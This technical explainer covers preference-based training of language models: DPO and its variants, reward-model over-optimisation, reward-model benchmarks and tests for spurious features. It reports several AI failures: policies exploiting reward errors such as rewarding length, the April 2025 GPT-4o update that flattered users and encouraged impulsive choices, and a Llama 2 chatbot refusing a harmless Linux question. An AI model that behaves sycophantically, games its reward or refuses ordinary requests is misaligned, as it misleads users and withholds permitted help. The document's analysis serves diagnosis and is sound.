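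Each label changes the policy in proportion to how wrong the prediction was. In the example with β = 1, a label for A has weight 0.25 and a label for B has weight 0.75. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

The DPO experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for the second stage of RLHF. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time.

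### What the derivation assumes

DPO assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that labellers compare two answers to the same prompt. If they compared answers to different prompts, the two $Z$ terms would not cancel. The reference policy must also give both answers nonzero probability, or the log-ratio is undefined.

The derivation also treats the policy as a table with a separate, freely adjustable probability for every answer to every prompt. DPO can then write the reward as a log-ratio without losing generality, because any reward function differs from some log-ratio by an amount that depends only on the prompt. That amount doesn't affect the predicted labels or the best policy.

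A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so making one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others.

### When the policy can't express the reward

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show what DPO does with a limited policy. Each setting of the policy's parameters stands for one implicit reward function, and together these make up a set $\mathcal{R}$. With unlimited labels, DPO chooses

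$$\arg\min_{\hat r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{A,B} n_{AB}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{AB} \,\|\, \hat p_{AB}\big)$$

where $n_{AB}$ is the number of labels on a pair, $p_{AB}$ is the true chance that a labeller prefers A, and $\hat p_{AB}$ is the chance that the implicit reward predicts. If the true reward is in $\mathcal{R}$, DPO finds it however the developer chose the pairs. If it isn't, DPO is misspecified, and the numbers $n_{AB}$ determine which wrong reward it settles on.

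Their example has one prompt and three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where each answer has probability 1/3 and the expected reward is 2.

The implicit reward of answer 1 exceeds that of answer 3 by βθ. Suppose nearly all the labels compare these two answers. The true gap is 2 − 1 = 1, so 73% of labellers prefer answer 1, and DPO matches them by setting βθ = 1. With β = 10, θ is 0.1 and the probabilities become 36.7%, 30.1% and 33.2%. The expected reward is then

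$$2 \times 0.367 + 3 \times 0.301 + 1 \times 0.332 = 1.968$$

Every label was sound, but the best answer has become the least likely and the average reward has fallen. With β = 1, θ would be 1 and the expected reward would be 1.845.

For any θ, the expected reward simplifies to

$$2 + \frac{e^{-\theta} - 1}{e^\theta + e^{-\theta} + 1}$$

which is above 2 only if θ is negative. The parameter can favour answer 1 over answer 3 only by moving away from answer 2, and answer 2 is worth more than either. The table shows where DPO ends up with β = 10 and different sets of labels.

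| Pairs that labellers compared | θ | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all 1 against 3 | 0.1 | 1.968 |
| Equal numbers of each pair | −0.043 | 2.014 |
| Nearly all 1 against 2 | −0.05 | 2.017 |
| Nearly all 2 against 3 | −0.2 | 2.073 |

If labellers split the remaining labels evenly between the other two pairs, training starts to lower the reward once about 65% of the labels compare answer 1 with answer 3. Collecting more labels in the same proportions doesn't help. The reference policy already gives every answer a one-in-three chance, so better coverage doesn't help either.

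Two-stage RLHF sets θ to about −0.05 if its reward model is accurate. Its expected reward can't fall below the reference policy's, because the reference policy incurs no penalty and any replacement has to do at least as well after its penalty. However, this comparison favours the two-stage method, because Gopalan and colleagues assume that the first stage learns the true reward. A real reward model is also a neural network with limited capacity, and it has to learn from the same lopsided set of pairs.

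### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds a separate offset $\delta$ to the implicit reward of every labelled answer. The offsets let the model match label frequencies that the policy alone can't. Unrestricted offsets could fit every label and leave the policy with nothing to learn, so AuxDPO allows only those that would not change the policy RLHF produces. In the example, it may add the same amount to answers 1 and 2, and any amount to answer 3.

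With β = 10, the labels comparing answers 1 and 2 imply 20θ = −1, because equal offsets cancel, so θ = −0.05, as in RLHF. Offsets that put answers 1 and 2 ahead of answer 3 by 1.5 then account for the other labels. The few labels comparing answers 1 and 2 therefore determine θ, however many compare answers 1 and 3, though a small dataset might contain too few 1-versus-2 comparisons for a precise estimate.

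When a language model is trained on $n$ labelled pairs, AuxDPO adds $2n$ offsets and a penalty that keeps them close to the permitted offsets. The theory is an approximation that holds when β is large and the policy stays near the reference policy.

Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with up to ten options. They compared AuxDPO with DPO and two other direct methods: IPO, which uses a squared loss, and DPOP, a modified DPO by Arka Pal and colleagues. The model answered 25.4% of the questions correctly before training.

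| Training pairs | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
| Other MMLU-Pro questions, right answer against wrong | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

In further tests of whether a model scores the better of two answers higher, AuxDPO usually came first, though IPO beat it in one test of a 1-billion-parameter model. The main results don't include two-stage RLHF, so they don't show that AuxDPO matches it in practice. Some of the gains may not come from fixing the mismatch between reward and policy, because an offset for each answer could also absorb a wrong label that would otherwise have moved the policy.

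### What other losses take a label to mean

Several direct methods keep DPO's implicit reward and change only the function that turns a gap into a loss. If $g$ is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, write the loss as $f(g)$ with

$$f_{\text{DPO}}(g) = -\log\sigma(g), \qquad f_{\text{IPO}}(g) = \left(g - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2, \qquad f_{\text{SLiC}}(g) = \max(0,\, 1 - g)$$

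Raheja and Pochhi write IPO with a target of 1 instead of ½, which only rescales β. With their version, the gap in favour of A that minimises each loss is:

| Share of labellers who prefer A | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 100% | No limit | 1 | 1 or more |

DPO infers the difference in reward between two responses from the share of annotators who prefer one to the other, and this difference grows without limit as agreement becomes complete. If a dataset has one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous, so DPO keeps widening the difference. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) prevents this by giving the difference a finite target, set by the share preferring response A minus the share preferring response B. IPO therefore treats each label as one vote towards a win rate and does not need the Bradley-Terry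 model. SLiC uses only which response the majority prefers and ignores the size of the majority.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) doesn't need pairs at all. A labeller marks each answer as good or bad, and the loss has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \in \text{good}}\big[w(y)\,\ell_+(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \in \text{bad}}\big[w(y)\,\ell_-(y)\big]$$

where $w$ is a weight, and $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ are separate losses for good and bad answers. They are asymmetric because KTO draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which losses weigh more than equal gains.

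A KTO label records whether an answer meets a standard. Suppose both answers to a prompt are dangerous and a labeller picks the less dangerous one. DPO makes that answer more likely relative to the other. If the labeller had instead marked both as bad, KTO would discourage both. A developer who turns old comparisons into KTO data by labelling every preferred answer "good" would teach the model that the less dangerous answer is acceptable, when the labeller only judged it better than the other.

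Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) removes the reference policy and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. If $|W|$ and $|L|$ are the lengths of the two answers and $m$ is a required margin, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|W|}\log\pi(W \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|L|}\log\pi(L \mid x) - m\right)$$

SimPO drops the reference policy because the finished model doesn't use it to write answers, so the score it trains is closer to the one that guides generation. It averages log-probability over tokens because the total depends heavily on length. For example, an answer of 10 tokens with a probability of 50% each has a total of −6.9, and an answer of 40 tokens at 70% each has a total of −14.3. The longer answer has the lower total but the better average, −0.36 against −0.69. Under SimPO, a label therefore means that the preferred answer should be more probable per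 token, by at least the margin. The loss has no term that directly keeps the policy near its starting point.

### Scores for each token

DPO's derivation treats a whole answer as one action, although a language model produces it token by token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive the same loss with each token as an action. If $s$ is the text so far and $s'$ is the text after adding token $a$, the best policy satisfies

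$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

where the values $V^*$ include the future KL penalty. The right-hand side is the optimal advantage of the token. DPO therefore learns an advantage for every token, much as contrastive preference learning does for the steps of a robot.

The intermediate values cancel when summed over a whole answer, as they do for regret in a deterministic task, and the value of the shared prompt cancels when the two answers are compared. DPO can therefore fit any token-level reward, provided that both answers start from the same prompt and are complete.

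A label on a whole answer can teach the policy which parts were good. In one example, the researchers took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 dollars and the entry-level position to a management one. The DPO model's token scores identified the two errors and changed little elsewhere. The researchers present this as a qualitative indication and give a few more examples, but they did not measure how often it works.

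Under the token-level reading, the answer to which a DPO policy assigns the highest probability should also be the one with the highest KL-penalised reward, so searching for one is searching for the other. A test on Reddit summaries used beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the most probable ones. Keeping five partial answers raised the win rate against the preferred human-labelled summaries by 10–15%. Keeping more made the answers much longer and lowered the win rate, a sign of over-optimisation.

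They suggest extending DPO to conversations and to agents that use tools. The equation above assumes the next state is certain, which is true when a model adds a token but not when a user replies or a website returns a result. In those cases, training on outcome labels could reward good luck, as in the earlier gamble.

### Preferred answers that lose probability

DPO's loss depends on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, relative to the same ratio under the reference policy, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred and rejected answers a probability of 10% each, and training reduces these to 5% and 1%. With β = 1, the predicted chance that labellers choose the preferred answer rises from 50% to 83%, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18. The total probability of answers that nobody labelled rises from 80% to 94%.

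Rafailov and colleagues (2024) show that a fall of this kind is to be expected with a common training recipe. For answers drawn from the reference policy, the average implicit reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

For answers sampled from the reference policy, the average change in log-probability is 0 at the start of training and negative once the policy has changed. Developers often make the reference policy by fine-tuning a model on the preferred answers. If that policy reproduces the distribution of preferred answers, their log-probability must also fall on average.

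In an experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected summaries both fell after this initial fine-tuning, while the gap between them grew. Without the fine-tuning, the rewards of preferred summaries stayed above zero. A fall isn't always harmful, since the lost probability may go to answers better than any in the dataset. But no label confirms that those answers are better, and the researchers warn that the policy could overfit.

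Other researchers have looked for the cause in the training steps. Gopalan and colleagues cite studies of how a single DPO update can lower the probability of a preferred answer, by Pal and colleagues (2024), Noam Razin and colleagues (2024), and Chengtao Jian and colleagues (2025). The three-answer example is more troubling because, whatever path training takes, the best answer loses probability and a worse one gains it even when the optimiser minimises the loss exactly.

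### Rankings that disagree with the labels

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that models trained on preference labels often don't give the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

Part of the explanation is in the objective. When DPO fits a true reward gap $g$ perfectly,

$$\frac{\pi(W \mid x)}{\pi(L \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(W \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(L \mid x)}\; e^{\,g/\beta}$$

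Suppose the reference policy makes the rejected answer 1,000 times as likely as the preferred one, perhaps because the preferred one is longer. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.5, perfect training makes the preferred answer 7.4 times as likely relative to the rejected one as it was before. The implicit reward then ranks the pair correctly, although the rejected answer is still 135 times as likely. Two-stage RLHF would produce the same policy, because its KL penalty also keeps the policy close to the reference. Im and Li measure accuracy by how the implicit reward ranks each pair, while Gopalan and colleagues use the model's own scores for the answers, so the two papers' accuracy figures measure different things.

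Training can also make rankings worse. In Gopalan and colleagues' experiments, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback became 8% less accurate at ranking answers in RewardBench 2, relative to its starting accuracy. With AuxDPO, it became 18% more accurate than at the start. The same model improved by 55% when trained with DPO on pairs from RewardBench 2 itself, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in generalising preferences to new kinds of answer.

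*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses how training on one pair of answers changes the implicit reward of other answers. One factor in this change compares individual tokens. Suppose that in two similar contexts the model writes only "yes" or "certainly", with equal probability. The factor is +0.5 when the two answers use the same word and −0.5 when they use different ones. A label that favours "yes" can therefore lower the implicit reward of "certainly", even though a labeller would see no difference between them. If this effect is strong, developers who score answers with a DPO policy should test the policy on paraphrases.

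### Direct and two-stage training when labels break the model

If labels don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, switching from DPO to two-stage RLHF doesn't by itself remove the error, though Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), claims that it nearly does. According to the thesis, if people's choices depart from the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model by an amount ε, DPO loses expected reward at least in proportion to ε, while RLHF loses at most in proportion to ε². With ε = 0.1, these bounds would be 0.1 for DPO and 0.01 for RLHF, up to constants.

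The argument for DPO's loss also applies to an ordinary reward model. Suppose the true reward gap between two answers is 2, so that 88% of labellers should prefer the better one, and coin tosses replace 10% of the labels. The share falls to 84%, and DPO learns a gap of 1.68. A reward model of any size trained on the same labels minimises the same loss, so it also learns 1.68. A theorem in Guo's thesis assumes that the class of possible reward models contains one very close to the truth. Fitting the labels won't necessarily find that model, and the thesis's appendix of extended proofs doesn't include the theorem.

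The thesis's simulations favour RLHF but don't show the claimed pattern. The table gives expected reward with a reward model of width 1,024.

| ε | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.943 | 0.940 |
| 0.1 | 0.821 | 0.872 |
| 0.2 | 0.731 | 0.821 |

When ε doubles, RLHF's loss rises from 0.068 to 0.119, or about 1.75 times, whereas it would quadruple if it grew with ε². DPO's loss rises by nearly the same factor. RLHF loses roughly half as much as DPO in this setting, which is a useful advantage, but the results don't support the claim that the two losses grow differently with ε. Guo also estimates ε for real datasets from disagreement between annotators. The Bradley-Terry model already predicts disagreement, so these estimates probably overstate the misfit.

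Xu and colleagues take a different route with doubly robust preference optimisation (DRPO). It aims to maximise the policy's win rate against the reference policy, as IPO does, and estimates that win rate from two ingredients. One is a preference model $\hat g(y, y')$ that predicts the chance that people prefer $y$ to $y'$. The other is an estimate of the reference policy, by which they mean the model that wrote the labelled answers. For labelled answers $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, with $Z = 1$ if the labeller preferred $Y_1$ and 0 otherwise, the estimate is the average of

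$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(y,Y_1) + \hat g(y,Y_2)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\pi(Y_1)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y_1)} - \frac{\pi(Y_2)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y_2)}\right]\big(Z - \hat g(Y_1,Y_2)\big)$$

The first term is the preference model's prediction. The second term corrects that prediction by how much the labels differ from it, giving more weight to answers that the new policy would produce more often.

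Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equally often, 73% of people prefer A to B, and the new policy always gives A. Half of the new policy's comparisons are against another A, where it wins 50% of the time, and half are against B, where it wins 73%, so its true win rate is 61.5%. The table shows what three estimates converge to when the preference model wrongly predicts 50% for every pair, when the developer wrongly thinks the reference policy gives A 80% of the time, and when both errors occur.

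| Error | Preference model alone | Reweighted labels alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| Wrong preference model | 50.0% | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| Wrong reference policy | 61.5% | 38.4% | 61.5% |
| Both | 50.0% | 38.4% | 57.2% |

The doubly robust estimate is correct if either of its inputs is correct. Xu and colleagues classify PPO-based training as vulnerable to a wrong preference model or a wrong reward, but not to a wrong reference policy. DPO avoids learning a separate reward but depends on the reference policy, which may be unknown if the labelled answers came from several models. IPO doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model but also depends on the reference policy.

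DRPO's guarantee applies to the estimate, and training adds complications. The ratios in the second term can be very large for answers that the reference policy rarely gives, so the researchers cap them, which has a similar effect to misjudging the reference policy. They report that DRPO outperformed existing methods in their experiments. But the correction treats the labels as correct, so it can't help if labellers judged tone when the developer wanted accuracy.

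Random labelling errors give little reason to choose one direct method over another. Im and Li prove one guarantee for DPO, IPO and SLiC. If the two kinds of prompt in their setup are clearly separated and there are enough labels, the share of new pairs ranked wrongly stays near zero up to a flip rate somewhat below 50%. The gap below 50% shrinks roughly with $\sqrt{\log N / N}$ for $N$ labels, so it is about eight times smaller with 100,000 labels than with 1,000. When the kinds of prompt overlap or the flip rate is high, training needs far more labels. The proof assumes one-token answers and errors that are independent of the prompt, and it does not compare these methods with two-stage RLHF.

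Two-stage training has a clearer advantage in the answers it uses. Ordinary DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, while PPO keeps generating new answers and applies the KL penalty to them. Raheja and Pochhi describe a result by Yuda Song and colleagues that offline methods such as DPO need data covering the answers of every policy they might choose, while online reinforcement learning needs only those of the best one. In the earlier example, where unlabelled answers grew from 80% to 94%, DPO's loss would be the same whether those answers were excellent or nonsense.

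Developers can add fresh answers from the policy to direct training. Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) keeps the DPO loss on the labelled pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on these answers. Iterative DPO generates new pairs with the current policy, labels them and trains again, so it needs a labeller for every round. If a reward model fitted to the original labels is the labeller, it will repeat any misreading in those labels on answers that no person has seen.

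## Testing whether labels, reward and trained model still agree

A reward model that predicts held-out labels well can still train a worse policy. Held-out labels compare answers much like those the reward model learned from, but during training the policy starts to produce answers that were rare or missing in that data. Because the optimiser uses only the reward model's scores, it reinforces the highest-scoring answers whether they are good or the reward model has scored them wrongly.

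### One bad answer in a thousand

Suppose a chatbot usually answers a question in 100, 200 or 300 words, with equal probability, but one time in a thousand it repeats itself for 800 words. The three usual answers are worth 1, 2 and 3 points respectively, because the longer ones cover more of the question. The repetitive answer is worth nothing. The reward model has learned to give one point per 100 words. Length is a *spurious feature* here, which means it accompanied quality in the labelled answers but did not cause it.

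This reward model ranks 99.7% of pairs of different lengths correctly. The table shows the results of training the policy to the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective. A smaller β means a weaker penalty.

| β | Share of 800-word answers | Average learned reward | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.26 | 2.20 |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 2.67 | 2.31 |
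| 1 | 22.9% | 3.82 | 1.99 |
| 0.5 | 98.3% | 7.91 | 0.05 |

Mild training helps, because longer answers really are better up to 300 words. Stronger training ruins the policy while the learned reward keeps rising.

Lambert and Calandra (*The Alignment Ceiling*, 2023) call this kind of problem *objective mismatch*, a term from research on agents that learn a model of their environment and then plan with it. In RLHF, developers fit a reward model, train a policy and evaluate the result in separate steps, and they tend to assume that improving one step improves the others. Lambert and Calandra argue that this assumption can fail between any two of the three. One of their examples is a Llama 2 chatbot that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program. Direct methods such as DPO tie the reward to the policy, but either can still differ from what the final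 evaluation measures.

They also report that reward models often match at most 60–75% of held-out labels. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable because labellers disagree with each other. Even a perfect model would have missed about 16% of the InstructGPT labels, based on the earlier estimate of how often those labellers sided with the majority.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on how far the learned reward can mislead. If $\hat r$ is the learned reward and $r^*$ the true one, then for a policy π

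$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*]\big| \;\le\; C(\pi)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big]}$$

The square root is the typical error on the data that trained the reward model. The factor $C(\pi)$ measures how far the policy has moved from that data. With the same prompts in both places, it is

$$C(\pi) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2\right]}$$

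where $\pi_{\text{train}}$ is the policy, or mixture of policies, that wrote the labelled answers. In the example, the reward model is wrong by 8 points on one answer in a thousand, so its typical error is √(0.001 × 64) = 0.25. Before training, $C$ is 1. At β = 1 it is 7.3, which allows a gap of 1.85 between learned and true reward, and the actual gap is 1.83. At β = 0.5 it is 31, and the gap is 7.86. The reward model is the same throughout, and only the policy has changed.

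Labelling the policy's new answers reduces $C$, while more labels of the kind already collected can reduce only the typical error. New kinds of prompt have a similar effect to new kinds of answer, and Tang and colleagues show that the two factors can multiply. If the policy writes answers that could never have appeared in the training data, the theorem gives no guarantee. A developer usually can't calculate the bound, because labels show which answer won and not how far each score is from the truth.

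### Over-optimisation curves

Researchers call the decline in the lower rows of the table *over-optimisation*. In the best-known measurements, from 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton optimised policies against a learned reward and scored the results with a stronger reward model as a substitute for human judgement. As optimisation continued, the learned reward rose, while the stronger model's score typically rose, levelled off and then fell. Lambert and Calandra describe this pattern as predictable, both for PPO and for *best-of-N sampling*, which selects the answer with the highest learned reward from several and does not retrain the policy.

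Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) later found the same pattern in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, measuring correctness instead of using a stronger reward model's scores. For each of a set of questions with checkable answers, they collected 32 answers from the same language model. They then measured how often the answer a reward model scored highest was correct as the number of answers to choose from grew from 1 to 32. A good reward model should pick a correct answer more often when there are more to choose from. On a set of programming tasks, many reward models got worse, because a larger sample was more likely to include a wrong program that they scored too highly.

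This kind of test can miss errors in rare answers. In the length example, the best of 32 answers is worth 2.9 points on average, close to the maximum of 3, because the repetitive answer appears in only 3% of samples of that size. With 1,000 answers per sample, it appears in 63% of samples and the average falls to 1.1.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed over-optimisation during training in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. They used an existing reward model as the "ground truth" and trained other reward models on its labels. Policies trained on the learned rewards at first improved on the ground-truth measure, but they levelled off sooner than a policy trained directly on the ground truth, and some got worse. Using a reward model as the ground truth makes repeated measurements practical, but it can't reveal errors in how that model scores quality.

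### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Developers who download a reward model usually choose it by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with answers already marked as better or worse. How well that score predicts results depends on how they use the reward model.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In most categories, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. They tested 113 reward models on the benchmark, then had each choose the best of 16 answers to prompts from other tests. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) similarly reports that reward models with higher benchmark scores brought larger best-of-N gains in code and mathematics.

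The benchmark was a much weaker guide to PPO results. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 different reward models. Before training, it averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Among reward models that suited it, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all raised that average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO. Results dropped significantly when the reward model was built from a different base model than the policy or was trained on different prompts. Some of the benchmark's top-scoring reward models hardly helped. The researchers therefore advise reusing a good reward model's training recipe rather than the model itself. They reported the best checkpoint from each training run, so their figures would not show a later decline.

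Razin and colleagues explain part of the difference. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always the best choice. Policy training also depends on how far apart the scores are. They define *reward variance* as

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]$$

the spread of the scores that a reward model gives to answers the current policy is likely to write. If a policy writes three answers that score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the ranking may be perfect, but training gets almost no signal about which to make more likely. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by 10.

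To test this, the researchers compressed the ground-truth scores without changing their order, which gave a reward model with perfect accuracy. With all scores on the same scale, its variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for five ordinary reward models. The perfectly accurate model improved the policy significantly more slowly than the others. The table shows how well each property predicted the improvement in ground-truth reward after one pass through the training prompts.

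| Property of the reward model | Correlation with improvement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on answers from a standard dataset | −0.51 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.28 |
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.94 |

The negative correlations come from a handful of reward models, including the deliberately compressed one, and the researchers say the relationship can differ in other sets, so the correlations don't show that accuracy does harm. High variance alone isn't enough to improve the ground-truth reward. In a further experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own reward, but it was inaccurate and the ground-truth reward didn't rise to match. Variance also depends on the policy, and different starting policies did best with different reward models, so no single ranking of reward models can suit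 every developer.

Frick and colleagues made the most direct comparison with human judgement. They had nine leading reward models choose training pairs for the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained it with DPO on each set, and put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. After 12,190 votes, the best of them scored 1216, compared with 1178 for the Llama model before DPO. Four scored slightly below the Llama model, though within the margin of error. The reward models' scores on the original RewardBench were negatively correlated with these results.

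The best predictor was a reward model's accuracy on earlier human votes, with a correlation of 0.77. With only nine models, the usual formula puts the true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also tried many metrics, which makes it more likely that one would do well by chance. Accuracy in a reward model's weakest category predicted the results slightly better than its average accuracy, perhaps because training exploits the weakest point.

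The earlier votes also came from Chatbot Arena, so a taste shared by its visitors would raise both the reward model's accuracy and the trained model's score. This may have happened, because when Frick and colleagues adjusted the final scores for style, the human-vote metrics became slightly less predictive, while the metrics based on correct answers did not.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a change in reward passed the company's tests.

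The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A click records whether a user liked a reply at that moment, not whether the advice turned out well. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

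ChatGPT's training already combined several reward signals, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main one, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Suppose the main signal prefers a candid reply to a flattering one by 2 points, and the clicks prefer the flattering one by 3. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the candid reply wins by 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5. With equal weights it loses by the same amount, although neither signal has changed. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI gives no weights.)

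OpenAI ran four kinds of test before the release:

| Test | What happened |
|---|---|
| Fixed test sets for ability and behaviour | Results generally looked good; none of the release tests tracked sycophancy |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy |
| Safety tests | These dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users |
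| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the model |

The trial measured clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. The new reward used some of the same evidence, so a policy trained to earn thumbs-up could be expected to do well in the trial. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users than to the testers' doubts, and later said this was the wrong decision.

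The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to introduce an optional early-testing phase and give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

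The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI presented it as an early assessment. It published no experiment that removed only the click signal from the update, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy the clicks caused. Users' stored memories may also have made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

### Compare rival preference models on held-out labels

A developer can look for a mismatch in five steps. The first three need only labels and a reward model, so the developer can run them before any compute-intensive training.

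The first step is to find out which segment statistic fits the labels best. In the delivery game, this comparison gave losses of 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. A fair comparison has to allow for how consistently labellers choose. The developer can add a scale $k$ to each rival model,

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(k\,(g_A - g_B)\big)$$

where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the statistic's totals for the two segments, with regret counted as negative. The developer then fits $k$ on one part of the labels and compares losses on another.

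Leaving out this step can reverse the result. Suppose regret is the right statistic, every pair differs by 4 points of regret, and labellers pick the better segment 73% of the time. If $k$ is fixed at 1, the regret model predicts 98% and its loss is 1.1, far worse than the 0.69 from random guessing. Lowering $k$ to 0.25 brings the prediction to 73% and the loss to 0.58.

The comparison works best on pairs where the competing models predict different winners. The developer should keep each person's labels together in one split of the data, so that the test measures how well a model predicts the labels of new people. Including a trivial model also helps, such as one that uses only the number of words in each answer.

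A clearly lower loss for another candidate model than for the one the algorithm assumes indicates a mismatch. If every loss stays near 0.69, or the best $k$ is close to 0, none of the candidates describes what labellers compared. If length alone predicts the labels about as well as a trained reward model does, the reward model may have learned little besides length.

The comparison can rank only the candidates the developer thought of. It also can't separate partial return from regret on single chatbot answers, where the two predict the same labels. Even a perfect fit to the labels doesn't show that the labels answer the right question.

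### Put into words what the labels reward

For chatbots, it is more useful to compare the written instruction with the rule that labellers seem to have followed. Developers can look for that rule with *Inverse Constitutional AI*, a method that Arduin Findeis and colleagues introduced in 2024. A language model reads labelled pairs and proposes short principles that could explain the choices, such as "choose the more detailed answer". A language model then applies the principles to the pairs, and the developer keeps the ones that best reproduce the labels.

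Suppose a developer asked labellers to choose the more accurate answer in each pair and held out 1,000 of the labels. A judge applying "choose the more accurate answer" reproduces 580 of them, while one applying "choose the more detailed answer" reproduces 690. The two principles select different answers for 300 of the pairs, and the labels match the detail principle's choice on 205 of those. The developer should read some of the 205 before paying for more labels. The labellers may have been unable to check the facts, or the judge may be wrong about which answers are more accurate.

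A principle that predicts labels well but isn't in the instructions is a warning sign, and so is a principle in the instructions that predicts labels no better than chance. Buyl and colleagues' measures of annotator discretion serve a similar purpose when the developer already has a list of principles.

A principle that fits the labels isn't necessarily the reason labellers chose as they did. Detailed answers are often more accurate, more polite and better organised, and any of these qualities could have led to the same choices. The language model may propose principles that sound sensible and leave out odd ones, such as a preference for answers that start with the user's name. A criterion that decided only a few labels will probably not appear among the proposed principles, even if it matters a great deal in those cases.

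### Change one feature at a time

To separate the effects of features that usually occur together, a developer can change one feature of an answer, keep the content the same, and compare the scores of the two versions.

| Change | Result if the reward is sound | Sign of a spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a point in other words, adding 100 words | Score stays the same or falls | Score rises |
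| Replace "probably" with "certainly", with no new evidence | Score stays the same or falls | Score rises |
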